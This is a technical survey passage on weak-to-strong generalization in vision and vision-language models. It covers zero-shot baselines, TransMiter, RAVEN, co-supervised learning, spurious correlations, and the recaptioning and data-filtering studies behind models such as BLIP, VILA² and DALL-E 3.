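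The DomainNet comparison has no zero-shot scores, so the table below takes them from *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2024). That paper reports two sets of scores, which differ by up to six points, and the table shows them as ranges. Photographs have a single figure because only one set includes them.

| Style | Supervisor | CLIP zero-shot | Student with prototypes | Gain over supervisor | Gain over zero-shot |
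|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.15 | 67.8 to 71.4 | 73.10 | 5.95 | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| Infograph | 31.71 | 42.6 to 48.7 | 46.14 | 14.43 | −2.6 to 3.5 |
| Painting | 67.90 | 55.2 to 59.3 | 71.80 | 3.90 | 12.5 to 16.6 |
| Quickdraw | 46.70 | 12.5 to 13.1 | 47.96 | 1.26 | 34.9 to 35.5 |
| Real (photographs) | 85.10 | 81.7 | 85.41 | 0.31 | 3.7 |
| Sketch | 52.26 | 58.6 to 64.2 | 64.01 | 11.75 | −0.2 to 5.4 |

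On clip art, infographics and sketches, CLIP was probably better than its supervisor before it was trained on any weak labels. Those three styles account for about 85% of the student's total gain over the supervisors. On infographics, where the gain looks most impressive, at least three quarters of it was present before training. Training may even have made CLIP worse on that style, since all the probes scored well below CLIP's zero-shot range.

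Quickdraw is the reverse case, because CLIP recognises few of these rough drawings without help and the weak labels added about 35 points. CLIP learned the task from its supervisor and ended up only slightly better than it. On paintings, CLIP started at least eight points behind its supervisor and finished almost four ahead, which makes paintings the most convincing example of weak-to-strong generalization in the table.

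The Melbourne team do not name the version of CLIP behind their main results, so these comparisons are approximate. Clip art allows a closer comparison because they tested it separately with ViT-B/16. In that test, the supervisor scored 57.45%, the student 75.12% and the ceiling 76.89%, a PGR of 91%. Feng and colleagues report a zero-shot score of 71.4% for ViT-B/16 on clip art, so about 14 points of the student's 17.7-point lead over the supervisor were present before training.

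In another experiment that supports this conclusion, the team trained students on clip art with five different supervisors, whose accuracy ranged from 51.33% to 69.47%. With prototypes, the students scored between 71.84% and 72.47%. The 18-point difference between supervisors had almost no effect on student accuracy, as one would expect if most of the students' ability came from pretraining. (The results refer to BLIP, another vision-language model, so the student may not have been CLIP.) PGR is misleading here too, because it was 90% with the worst supervisor and 62.5% with the best, even though the best supervisor produced the better student.

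### Four scores to report

A study of a student that can already do the task should report scores for the supervisor, the zero-shot student, the weakly trained student and the ceiling on the same test images. The weakly trained student should beat both the supervisor and its own zero-shot score, because beating only the supervisor doesn't show that the training helped.

One way to combine the four scores is to replace the supervisor's score in the PGR with $b$, the higher of the supervisor's and the zero-shot student's:

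$$\frac{\text{student} - b}{\text{ceiling} - b}$$

For ViT-B/16 on clip art, this lowers the share of the gap recovered from 91% to 68%.

The zero-shot score depends on the wording of the descriptions, so a study should report the wording too. Feng and colleagues added the name of the style, as in "a clipart photo of a" followed by the class. This raised ViT-B/16's score from 71.4% to 73.8% on clip art and from 48.7% to 52.6% on infographics. With 73.8% as the baseline, the share recovered on clip art drops again, from 68% to 43%. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) reports that a vaguer hint, "a random style of a", helped a ResNet-50 version of CLIP slightly but generally made two larger versions worse.

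Averaging over several descriptions of each class makes the baseline less dependent on the wording of any one. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to average the embeddings of all of a class's descriptions and rescale the result to length 1.

Self-training is another useful baseline, because a student can improve by adapting to unlabelled pictures without a supervisor. Feng and colleagues had CLIP label pictures in the target style, then trained it on its confident answers. ViT-B/16 reached 76.5% on clip art this way, slightly above the 75.12% it reached with a weak supervisor. The two experiments may have used different training pictures, but the result makes it doubtful that the supervisor was needed for clip art. Self-training did not help on Quickdraw, where CLIP's own answers are mostly wrong.

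An experimenter with no correct labels could not tell which of these situations applied, so a related task with known answers is useful here too.

### Transferring a change instead of labels

Weak labels pull the student towards the supervisor's answers even where the student was right. *Transferable Model-agnostic Vision-Language Model Adaptation for Efficient Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents TransMiter, which partly avoids this by transferring to a stronger model what a weaker one learned in fine-tuning. TransMiter needs copies of the weaker model from before and after fine-tuning.

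An older method, EFT, is the simplest way to see the idea. Let $z$ stand for a model's raw similarity scores for the classes. EFT calculates

$$\hat z_{\text{strong}} = z_{\text{strong}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{weak, tuned}} - z_{\text{weak, original}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the weaker model calls dim egrets herons both before and after fine-tuning. Its labels would train a student to do the same. The difference between its two sets of scores is small, however, so a stronger model that recognises the egret can keep its answer.

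EFT has to run three models on every new picture. TransMiter learns the correction once, in a small adapter, and then needs only the stronger model:

1. The adapter trains on unlabelled pictures to turn the original weak model's scores into those of the tuned one. It also receives scores for several hundred unrelated class names, which give it a fuller description of each picture.
2. Both original models process the same pictures. A direct calculation finds the rotation that best lines up the stronger model's scores with the weaker one's inside the adapter.
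3. The adapter, with this rotation built in, corrects the stronger model's scores. The stronger model itself does not change.

The extra class names and the rotation both matter. With a plain adapter, the larger ViT-L/14 averaged 76.25%, well below the tuned ViT-B/16 that supplied the correction. Adding both raised its average to 82.51%.

Park and colleagues report all four scores, averaged here over 11 datasets. They fine-tuned the weaker models and the ceiling models on 16 correctly labelled images per class, using one of two prompt-learning methods.

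| Weaker and stronger model | Tuned weaker model | Stronger model, zero-shot | With TransMiter | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 (CoOp) | 73.39 | 65.33 | 77.16 | 79.92 | 58% |
| ResNet-50, ViT-L/14 (CoOp) | 73.39 | 72.54 | 80.39 | 84.57 | 63% |
| ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 (CoOp) | 79.92 | 72.54 | 82.05 | 84.57 | 46% |
| ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 (PromptSRC) | 81.74 | 72.54 | 82.51 | 85.17 | 22% |

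In every pairing, the corrected model scored higher than both the tuned weaker model and its own zero-shot baseline. The zero-shot baseline was below the tuned weaker model's score, so pretraining alone cannot explain the corrected model's lead over the weaker model.

For the last pairing, Park and colleagues also trained ViT-L/14 on the weaker model's outputs with PromptKD, a distillation method. The student averaged 78.75%, better than zero-shot but three points below its teacher. PromptKD normally trains a small model from a large one, so a method designed for weak supervisors might have done better.

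The averages include some failures. In the same pairing, TransMiter scored below the weaker model on aircraft types and on satellite images, where it reached 86.95% against the weaker model's 91.02%. The stronger model's zero-shot score on satellite images was only 60.33%, so staying close to its original answers was probably a handicap. On food photographs the PGR was 93%, but ViT-L/14's zero-shot score was already above the weaker model's, and the adapter raised it by only 0.75 points.

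The adapter also helped mainly on classes the weaker model had seen. When the weaker model had trained on only some of the classes, the stronger one improved from 76.71% to 85.27% on those classes, but only from 80.85% to 81.07% on the others.

Besides accuracy on ordinary pictures, a student should perhaps inherit resistance to adversarial pictures, which an attacker has altered to make a model fail. In *Robust SuperAlignment*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that standard weak-to-strong training typically does not pass this resistance on, because the training pictures normally include no adversarial ones. Their method gives some training examples more weight than others and refines the weak model's guidance, and they report that it made large vision-language models more robust without labelled data.

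## Labelling unfamiliar images: distribution shift, misleading backgrounds and several supervisors

In the ImageNet experiment, AlexNet labelled photographs similar to its training data. In practice, a supervisor often has to label pictures from a new camera, hospital or season. This distribution shift makes the weak labels less accurate and can make their errors easier for a student to copy.

Suppose a bird classifier learned from daytime photographs and tells egrets from herons mainly by colour. On new daytime photographs it makes mistakes for many reasons, such as an odd pose or a branch in front of the bird. It then labels infrared photographs, in which every bird is grey. It labels nearly all the egrets as herons, always for the same reason, which leaves few correctly labelled egrets to offset the mistake.

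### Corrupted ImageNet photographs

For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon and colleagues had AlexNet, which had trained only on clean photographs, label the corrupted ones in ImageNet-C. The student, a DINO ResNet-50 with a linear probe, trained on AlexNet's labels for one type of corruption and then took a test on other photographs with the same corruption. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

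| Photographs | AlexNet | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.3 | 64.0 | 74 |
| Changed brightness | 42.7 | 58.6 | 40 |
| Elastic distortion | 40.2 | 52.6 | 20 |
| JPEG compression | 37.7 | 53.0 | 10 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 47.3 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1 | 40.1 | −1 |
| Glass blur | 10.7 | 30.9 | −9 |

The published count of 11 failures out of 19 averages two versions of the experiment. With the standard AlexNet, shown in the table, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was negative for 6 types of corruption. When Jeon and colleagues retrained AlexNet's final layer from five random starting points, it was negative for 14. (One of the 14 is fog, for which the published accuracies put the student very slightly ahead.)

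Most of these failures were small, and even in the worst case, glass blur, the student finished less than two points below AlexNet. The bigger problem is how little the students learned. With Gaussian noise, about 95% of AlexNet's labels were wrong, and the student finished roughly 35 points below what it could have achieved with correct labels.

### How much is due to the capability gap?

AlexNet is much less accurate on corrupted photographs, and a less accurate supervisor would be a problem even without distribution shift. Liu and Alahi studied this on ordinary ImageNet photographs by retraining AlexNet's classification head, its final layer, for different numbers of steps. PGR was high when the supervisor's accuracy was close to the student's ceiling of about 74%, and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse.

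PGR already accounts for the size of the gap, so its fall as the gap widens is worse than it may sound. If PGR stayed at 50%, a supervisor that scored 50% would produce a student at 62%, and a supervisor that scored 30% would produce one at 52%. Because PGR falls, the second student scores below 52%. However, the experiment used one type of supervisor, and a partly trained head may make different mistakes from a well-trained classifier labelling unfamiliar images.

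Supervisor accuracy cannot explain all the ImageNet-C results. The AlexNet supervisors with retrained final layers scored 9.2% on photographs with defocus blur and 9.6% on those with glass blur. Yet the student scored 0.1 points higher than its supervisor on defocus blur and 1.7 points lower on glass blur. The supervisors' errors probably followed a different pattern on each type of blur, although the lower ceiling for glass blur may also have contributed.

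### New cameras, hospitals and dates

Artificial noise only crudely imitates the changes a supervisor would meet in use, so Jeon and colleagues also used wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and satellite images from a different period (FMoW). AlexNet trained on the familiar part of each dataset, then labelled the unfamiliar part for a DINO ViT-B/8 student. The student trained on 70% of the unfamiliar images and was tested on another 20%. The researchers used the remaining 10% to choose settings.

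| Pictures | AlexNet | Student, naive training | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 43.83 | 46.82 | 94.76 | 4.2 |
| Tissue slides | 66.90 | 67.83 | 97.93 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images | 26.18 | 25.68 | 59.72 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.90 | 66.83 | 74.49 | 61.0 |

All figures are percentages averaged over ten runs. The published PGRs do not exactly match those calculated from the average accuracies. The ceilings show that DINO's features were good enough for the wildlife photographs and tissue slides, so the labels were the main obstacle.

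Several copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random seeds had accuracies within about two points of each other on familiar pictures, but on pictures from the new wildlife cameras their accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Different copies did best at different camera locations. An experimenter who picks one copy by its score on familiar pictures could easily pick a poor supervisor for the new ones.

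### RAVEN: learning which supervisor to trust

Older methods for combining several sources of weak labels usually assume that the relationship between the weak labels and the true ones stays the same, as *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. Distribution shift can break that relationship. RAVEN, the method of Jeon and colleagues, instead estimates the supervisors' reliability on the new pictures while the student trains:

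1. Several supervisors, usually three AlexNets with different random seeds, label the new pictures with probabilities.
2. The student's linear probe trains only on the pictures for which all the supervisors choose the same class. Each supervisor has equal weight. This stage lasts for 10%, 20% or 50% of training.
3. The student then trains on all the pictures. Its target is a weighted average of the supervisors' probabilities, $\sum_i \theta_i f_i(x)$, where $f_i(x)$ is the soft label from supervisor $i$ and the weights $\theta_i$ add up to 1.
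4. After each batch, the training program adjusts both the probe and the weights to reduce the loss. The supervisors themselves do not change.

If the student is held fixed for a moment, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \theta_i C_i$$

where $C_i$ is the average cross-entropy between supervisor $i$'s labels and the student's predictions. The easiest way to reduce $L$ is to move weight to the supervisor with the lowest $C_i$, which is usually the one that agrees most with the student.

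At the start of training, the probe's predictions are close to random, so the weight could go to whichever supervisor's labels happen to resemble them. The student would then train on labels much like its own bad guesses. To try to prevent this, the method starts with equal weights on the pictures where the supervisors agree, because those labels are more likely to be correct.

| Pictures | Three supervisors, equal weights | RAVEN, three supervisors | PGR, equal weights | PGR, RAVEN |
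|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 49.38 | 52.79 | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Tissue slides | 72.18 | 73.67 | 17.1 | 21.5 |
| Satellite images | 27.54 | 29.46 | 4.3 | 10.1 |
| ImageNet, no shift | 67.11 | 67.90 | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Jeon and colleagues report a 55% improvement over equal weights on unfamiliar images, which is a relative increase in average PGR from 10.4% to 16.1% and corresponds to about two points of accuracy. Averaging three supervisors had already added about three points to naive training. With seven supervisors, RAVEN reached 55.46% on the wildlife photographs, still 39 points below the ceiling. On ImageNet-C, it turned most of the negative PGRs positive, but 13 of its 17 positive PGRs were below 3%.

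Learning the weights mattered more than the cautious first stage. Without that stage, RAVEN's average accuracy on the three unfamiliar datasets fell from 51.97% to 51.37%, though its accuracy on satellite images rose slightly. Giving each supervisor a separate weight for every picture lowered the average to 50.11%, perhaps because so many weights are hard to learn.

In most runs, RAVEN gave the best supervisor the highest weight. Its average was slightly above the 51.66% that a student reached when the experimenters used correct labels to choose its best supervisor. But on wildlife photographs and tissue slides, RAVEN missed the best supervisor in the runs where the supervisors differed more in accuracy, which is when a good choice matters most.

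Jeon and colleagues explain RAVEN's success by assuming that the supervisors' average prediction usually matches the best supervisor's. A student trained on the average will then resemble the best supervisor and give it more weight. The assumption could easily fail. If two of three supervisors label every infrared egret a heron, the average prediction will also be heron, and RAVEN will probably move weight away from the supervisor that is right. Supervisors that differ only in their random seeds are especially likely to share mistakes, and they are a poor model of human annotators with different training.

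### Co-supervised learning: assigning specialists to pictures

RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset, which wastes the knowledge of a supervisor that is good at only a few classes. In co-supervised learning, Liu and Alahi choose a supervisor for each picture from a group of specialists. On ImageNet, they divided the 1,000 classes among two, then four, then eight AlexNets, so that each of the eight covered 125 classes. The procedure is:

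1. The student first trains on labels from a generalist that covers every class.
2. Each specialist labels every picture. The program assigns the picture to the specialist whose output is closest to the student's current prediction.
3. A filter removes suspicious labels.
4. The student trains on the remaining labels, and the process repeats with a larger group of narrower specialists.

The student's prediction only has to be roughly right for the assignment to work. Suppose the student mistakes a stork for an egret. A bird specialist might give 30% to egret and 60% to stork, while a vehicle specialist gives egret almost nothing. The program therefore assigns the picture to the bird specialist, which labels it "stork", and the student can learn from the correct label.

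To filter the labels, Liu and Alahi train a temporary student on each specialist's labels. They keep a label only if the temporary student's top three classes broadly agree with those of both the specialist and the main student. This discards labels that look implausible, but it can also discard the correct labels that would have improved the student most.

If an oracle had assigned each picture to the right specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists would have raised label accuracy by more than five points. Assignment by the student achieved about two thirds of that improvement. Eight specialists with the filter raised PGR by more than 15 percentage points over the single generalist. On DomainNet, six specialists, one for each style of picture, raised it by 17 points with hard labels and 14 with soft ones.

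Much of this improvement came from better supervision. Choosing among 125 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, so the specialists together were a stronger supervisor than the generalist. Co-supervised learning is useful when such specialists exist, but its higher PGR does not mean the student became better at overcoming a given set of supervisor errors.

Jeon and colleagues adapted co-supervised learning to unfamiliar images by training specialists on different camera locations, hospitals or periods. It reached 49.83% on wildlife photographs, 70.00% on tissue slides and 28.70% on satellite images, while RAVEN, with the same number of supervisors, reached 55.46%, 73.45% and 31.85%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, co-supervised learning was ahead by only 0.25 points. One likely reason for RAVEN's lead on unfamiliar images is that none of the specialists was trained on the new camera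 locations.

### Misleading backgrounds

A shift can also be a change in how often familiar things appear together. If most waterbirds in the supervisor's training photographs are on water, the supervisor may learn to use water as a clue, which fails for a duck on grass. This kind of clue is called a spurious correlation. In a study of such correlations, Liu and colleagues varied the share of unusual combinations, which they call the minority group, separately in the supervisor's training data and in the pictures the student learned from.

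Their theory covers a simplified regression task. When the student has plenty of weakly labelled pictures, and its features represent the background very differently from the supervisor's, the errors of the two models are proportional to

$$\text{supervisor: } p + m(t-\ell)^2 \qquad \text{student: } 1 + m(u-\ell)^2$$

Here $\ell$, $u$ and $t$ are the minority's shares of the supervisor's training data, the student's data and the test data. The number $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the amount of background detail mixed into the supervisor's features, and $m$ measures how sharply those features separate the minority from the majority.

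With $p = 3$, $m = 30$ and a balanced test ($t = 0.5$), a supervisor trained with a minority share of 5% has an error of about 9.1. A student trained on pictures with the same 5% share has an error of 1, but one trained on evenly balanced pictures has an error of about 7.1. The balanced set contains many more pictures that the supervisor labels badly, so the student learns more of the supervisor's mistakes.

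The student can also do worse than its supervisor. With a minority share of 40% in the supervisor's data and 10% in the student's, the supervisor's error is 3.3 and the student's is 3.7. More weakly labelled pictures would not help, because the formula already assumes that the student has plenty.

Liu and colleagues then tried their ten supervisor-student pairs on real classification tasks with balanced test sets. They made one of the datasets, BG-COCO, by placing cats and dogs in front of different scenes. The last two columns count the pairs for which increasing the minority share of the student's data changed the student's gain in average accuracy as the theory predicts.

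| Dataset | Usual combination | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: gain rose | Biased supervisor: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water, landbirds on land | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Young women, old men | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Objects on backgrounds typical of their class | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

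Training the student on more varied images can make it worse if the supervisor did not learn from similar variety. Balancing the student's data generally helps when the labels are correct, but often makes the student worse when the supervisor is biased.

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose has three steps. The student trains on the weak labels as usual. The experimenter then selects the pictures on which the student is most confident, for example the top 40%. Finally, the student trains again on the weak labels for those pictures, with the generalized cross-entropy loss

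$$L = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p_y$ is the student's probability for the weak label. As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With $q = 0.7$, a label to which the student gives only 1% has about 4% of the influence it would have under ordinary cross-entropy, so the student can largely ignore labels it finds very unlikely.

The retrained students were more accurate than naively trained ones in 67 of 70 comparisons. Average accuracy improved by 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. These are relative improvements, so a 7% improvement on 80% accuracy would be 5.6 points. Unlike PGRs, they do not measure how close the students came to their ceilings. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group improved by 32% when the supervisor was biased and the student's pictures were balanced, and by 10% in the reverse case.

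When the supervisor is biased, selecting confident predictions helps partly because it removes most of the minority pictures, which have the worst labels. The student is then retrained on few minority pictures and has to rely on its pretrained features for them. Nobody has to mark which pictures belong to the minority, but the experimenter still has to choose $q$ and the fraction of pictures to keep. Choosing them well may require a balanced validation set with correct labels.

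### Checks before trusting weak labels on new pictures

An experimenter can measure supervisor disagreement without correct labels by training at least two supervisors and comparing how often they disagree on familiar and on new pictures. When two supervisors choose different classes for a picture, at most one of them is right, so if they disagree on a fraction $d$ of the pictures, their average accuracy is at most $1 - d/2$. For example, if they disagree on 60% of the new pictures, their average accuracy on the new pictures is at most 70%. Low disagreement is weaker evidence about accuracy, since supervisors trained on the same data may all have learned to associate water with waterbirds.

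A small correctly labelled sample can reveal shared mistakes. Liu and Alahi note that even a tiny set of expert labels can show much about how common errors are and what pattern they follow, though in the situations that motivate weak-to-strong research, there may be no expert able to provide them. With 200 randomly chosen pictures, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points. A sample of this size is large enough to distinguish a supervisor that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 30% of the time, but too small to detect a gain of one or two points.

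The same sample can be used to compare the student with its supervisor if neither was trained on it. Suppose the sample has 300 pictures, of which 30 are labelled correctly only by the student and 15 only by the supervisor. The student is then 5 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of about 2.2 points.

**Accuracy by group** is necessary because an average can hide poor accuracy on a small group. If 95% of the waterbirds are on water, and the supervisor labels 95% of those correctly but only 30% of the ones on land, its overall accuracy on waterbirds is still about 92%. Camera location, hospital, scanner, date and time of day are useful ways to group pictures at first, since they are often recorded with the picture. The labelled sample should include extra pictures from the rare groups, because 200 random waterbirds would include only about ten on land. If the supervisor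 does badly on one group, the safest course is to get correct labels for that group or leave the group's weak labels out of training, and then to test the student on that group separately.

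## Writing captions: weaker captioners as teachers of vision-language and image-generation models

A caption can include many facts about a picture, not just one as a class label does. A weak captioner may name a bird correctly but put it on the wrong side of the pond and leave out the other birds. A student model that learns from such captions can improve in some respects and pick up new faults in others.

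### Why researchers rewrite web captions

Vision-language models usually train on pictures from the web and their accompanying text. Much of this text is alt-text, which website owners write for search engines and for people who cannot see the picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, is the captioning study behind OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. It reports that the text accompanying web pictures tends to omit background objects (such as the sink in a kitchen), the number and position of objects, their colours and sizes, and any writing in the picture. Some of the text is unrelated to the picture. In one of the paper's examples, the text for a photograph of a bathtub is an advertisement for a plumbing shop.

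Recaptioning replaces or supplements this text. The usual procedure is:

1. A captioner learns from pictures that people have described carefully.
2. It writes new captions for the web pictures.
3. In some studies, a filter discards captions that do not match their pictures.
4. The researchers mix the new captions with the original text.
5. Another model, the student, trains on the mixture.

The student may be a captioner, a classifier such as CLIP, or an image generator. Only a student captioner can surpass its teacher at captioning.

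### BLIP's captioner and filter

Li, Li and colleagues (2022) built the captioner and filter in *BLIP* from the same vision-language model. They pretrained it on 14 million pictures, most of them with web text. They then fine-tuned two copies on COCO's human-written captions, one to write captions and the other to judge whether a text matches a picture. For a web photograph with the text "from bridge near my house", the captioner wrote "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". The filter discarded any web text or generated caption that did not match its picture. They then trained a new model on the remaining texts and the human captions.

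The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption's wording matches captions people wrote for the same picture. NoCaps contains many objects that COCO's captions do not cover.

| Pictures | Captioner and filter | Student | COCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | None | Base | 127.8 | 102.2 |
| 14 million | Base | Base | 129.7 | 105.1 |
| 129 million | None | Base | 130.1 | 105.4 |
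| 129 million | Base | Base | 131.4 | 106.3 |
| 129 million | Large | Base | 133.3 | 109.6 |
| 129 million | None | Large | 135.5 | 112.5 |
| 129 million | Large | Large | 136.7 | 113.2 |

The rows without a captioner also show roughly how well the captioners performed, since each captioner was a model of this kind fine-tuned on COCO. With 14 million pictures, the student therefore beat its captioner by about 1.9 points on COCO and 2.9 on NoCaps. Longer training does not explain the gain. When Li and colleagues repeated the web text to match the size of the rewritten dataset, the COCO score was 127.7.

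However, the captioner and student were the same size, and the student also trained on COCO's human captions before it was tested. This setup is self-training, as in Noisy Student. When a large captioner taught a base student, the student scored about two points below its captioner on COCO, as expected in ordinary distillation. The table doesn't include a base captioner teaching a large student, the combination that would have tested weak-to-strong generalization.

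BLIP also depends on good human captions from the start. *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) suggests that the method works best when clean captions exist for the kind of images used in the final task.

### VILA² and repeated recaptioning

BLIP went through the cycle once. *VILA²* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) repeated it with a vision-language model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model rewrote the captions for its training pictures, a new copy trained on the same pictures with the new captions, and that copy rewrote the captions again.

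The table shows four of the eight benchmarks and the average of all eight, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | VQAv2 | ScienceQA | TextVQA | MMMU | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 79.6 | 68.4 | 61.6 | 33.8 | 61.6 |
| Round 1 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Round 2 | 80.8 | 71.5 | 63.5 | 35.2 | 63.2 |
| Round 3 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 63.7 | 35.5 | 63.4 |
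| Round 4 | 80.7 | 71.2 | 63.6 | 35.0 | 63.3 |
| Round 3 plus spatial specialist | 81.1 | 72.9 | 65.0 | 36.8 | 64.0 |

Fang and colleagues describe three useful rounds, but the first produced 1.4 of the 1.8 points gained. The second and third added about 0.2 points each, which could easily be chance. Captions also lengthened most in the first round, from about 12 words to 101, then levelled off near 126. Training for one or two extra passes on the original captions gave almost no improvement, so the first-round gain probably came from the new captions.

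Eleven people also judged which captions for 200 pictures contained fewer invented details. Captions from later rounds won 71.6% of comparisons with the original text, but only 54.6% of comparisons with first-round captions.

To get past the plateau, the team fine-tuned specialists on additional data. The spatial specialist learned from a million conversations about object positions, built from 3D scenes in which those positions were known. Its captions raised the average by another 0.6 points, though scores on two benchmarks, GQA and LLaVA-Bench, fell. The gain came partly from new, mostly correct information about the scenes, so it does not show that a model can keep improving by training on its own captions.

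### Captions for image generators

An image generator does the captioner's task in reverse, producing a picture from text. For DALL-E 3, Betker and colleagues built a captioner that predicts each word $t_j$ from the words before it and from CLIP's embedding $F(i)$ of the picture. Training maximizes

$$\sum_j \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, F(i))$$

After training on web text, the captioner gave as few details as the people who wrote that text. The team therefore fine-tuned one version on short captions of the main subject and another on long descriptions that included the background, colours, style and visible writing.

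They then trained three generators with the same design on the same pictures. The first used only the original captions, the second 95% short synthetic captions, and the third 95% long synthetic captions. The team used CLIP's similarity score to measure how well the generated pictures matched their prompts. Both generators trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the first when the prompts were original captions, and much higher when the prompts were long synthetic captions. In a second comparison, scores rose as the synthetic share increased from 80% to 90% and 95%. A generator trained on 65% synthetic captions was so far behind that the team stopped training it early.

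DALL-E 3 was trained on a mix of captions that was 95% synthetic. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, GPT-4 with image input judged 70.4% of its pictures correct, compared with 49.0% for DALL-E 2. When GPT-4 first expanded the prompts into long descriptions, the scores rose to 81.0% and 52.4%. Betker and colleagues warn that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, so the three matched generators are better evidence for the effect of captions.

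Other researchers found similar benefits. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, retraining the image generator Stable Diffusion on better captions raised the share of pictures that people judged successful from 29.25% to 48.06%. The paper suggests that captioners may describe pictures well because they are larger than the generators or have trained for longer. In that case, the generator is learning from a stronger model. *Precision or Recall?* (Cheng, Patel and Yang, 2024) reports that generators trained on synthetic captions behave much like those trained on human ones.

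Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, applied the method to about 1.3 billion pictures and released the captions as Recap-DataComp-1B. Their captioner used a language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained CLIP models and image generators on different mixtures of old and new captions. The table shows CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and at finding the right COCO picture for a caption. For the generators, it shows FID, which measures how much generated pictures, as a group, differ from real ones (lower is better).

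| Original captions in the mixture | CLIP: ImageNet | CLIP: finding pictures | Generator: FID, short prompts | Generator: FID, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 | 27.8 |
| 10% | 58.4 | 40.5 | 36.0 | 27.2 |
| 50% | 67.2 | 42.7 | 35.3 | 30.2 |
| 100% | 69.7 | 37.7 | 32.5 | 36.2 |

The best mixture depends on the task. CLIP retrieved images most accurately when trained on an equal mix of original and new captions, but it classified ImageNet best when trained on the original captions alone. The generator trained only on new captions had the better FID with long prompts but the worse FID with short ones. The long prompts came from the same captioner as the training captions, so this test favours generators that have adapted to that captioner's style. The same caution applies to the DALL-E 3 team's tests with synthetic prompts.

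### Choosing captions instead of writing them

A small model can also supervise a larger one by selecting its training data. The larger model then learns from text that people wrote, and the small model only decides which image-text pairs to keep. A CLIP model, for example, can discard pairs whose image and text embeddings have a similarity below a threshold.

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, found that a model's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how well it filtered training data for CLIP. They had different models filter the same 128 million image-text pairs from the web, then trained a new CLIP model on each selection. One model with 30% lower ImageNet performance than OpenAI's CLIP was just as good a filter.

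The quality of the filter's own training data mattered more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million fairly clean pairs and replaced a growing share of them with unfiltered web data. The filter's ImageNet accuracy fell gradually, but its usefulness as a filter collapsed as soon as they added a small share of unfiltered data. One plausible explanation is that a filter has to detect mismatches between text and picture, and training on mismatched pairs teaches it to accept such pairs. It can still learn to recognise ImageNet's classes from the pairs that match.

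The type of filter also affected the student's ImageNet accuracy, which was 17.6% without filtering, 24.2% with a classifier trained to select pictures resembling ImageNet's, and 28.9% with a CLIP filter trained on clean pairs. The classifier's only input was the picture, so it could not detect a good photograph paired with irrelevant text.

For their final dataset, Fang and colleagues used a small ViT-B/32 to select the best 15% of 12.8 billion pairs. A larger ViT-L/14 trained on the selection scored 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points above the same architecture trained on DataComp-1B, an earlier filtered dataset. The small model thus improved the training of a larger one, but it relied heavily on human work, having been trained on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions and then on the training sets of ImageNet and two captioning datasets. In a smaller test, this last step raised the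 student's ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points but its average over 38 tasks by only 1.0, so the filter was probably favouring data that resembled ImageNet.

*Filter Like You Test* (2025), a later method, does this deliberately, using ImageNet's training set as the default target when it trains its filter. A student's ImageNet score then depends partly on correct ImageNet labels, even if the student never trained on them.

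### Captioning errors that reach the student

Long captions give a captioner more chances to invent things. In the first round of *VILA²*, the caption for a photograph of Boris Johnson on a bicycle mentioned a basket that wasn't there. The team measured the effect of such errors with POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are present in a picture. The model trained on the original captions scored 84.2. Training on rewritten captions alone lowered the score to 81.0, but training on both raised it to 85.0. Captions generated with a prompt for a brief description gave the highest score, 87.0, but led to little or no improvement on most other benchmarks.

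It also helps to keep the filter separate from the captioner. In the BLIP experiments, the filter rejected 25% of captions when the two were separate models, but only 8% when they shared most of their parameters. The student trained with the shared version scored 1.6 points lower on NoCaps, probably because the filter tended to miss the errors of a captioner so similar to itself.

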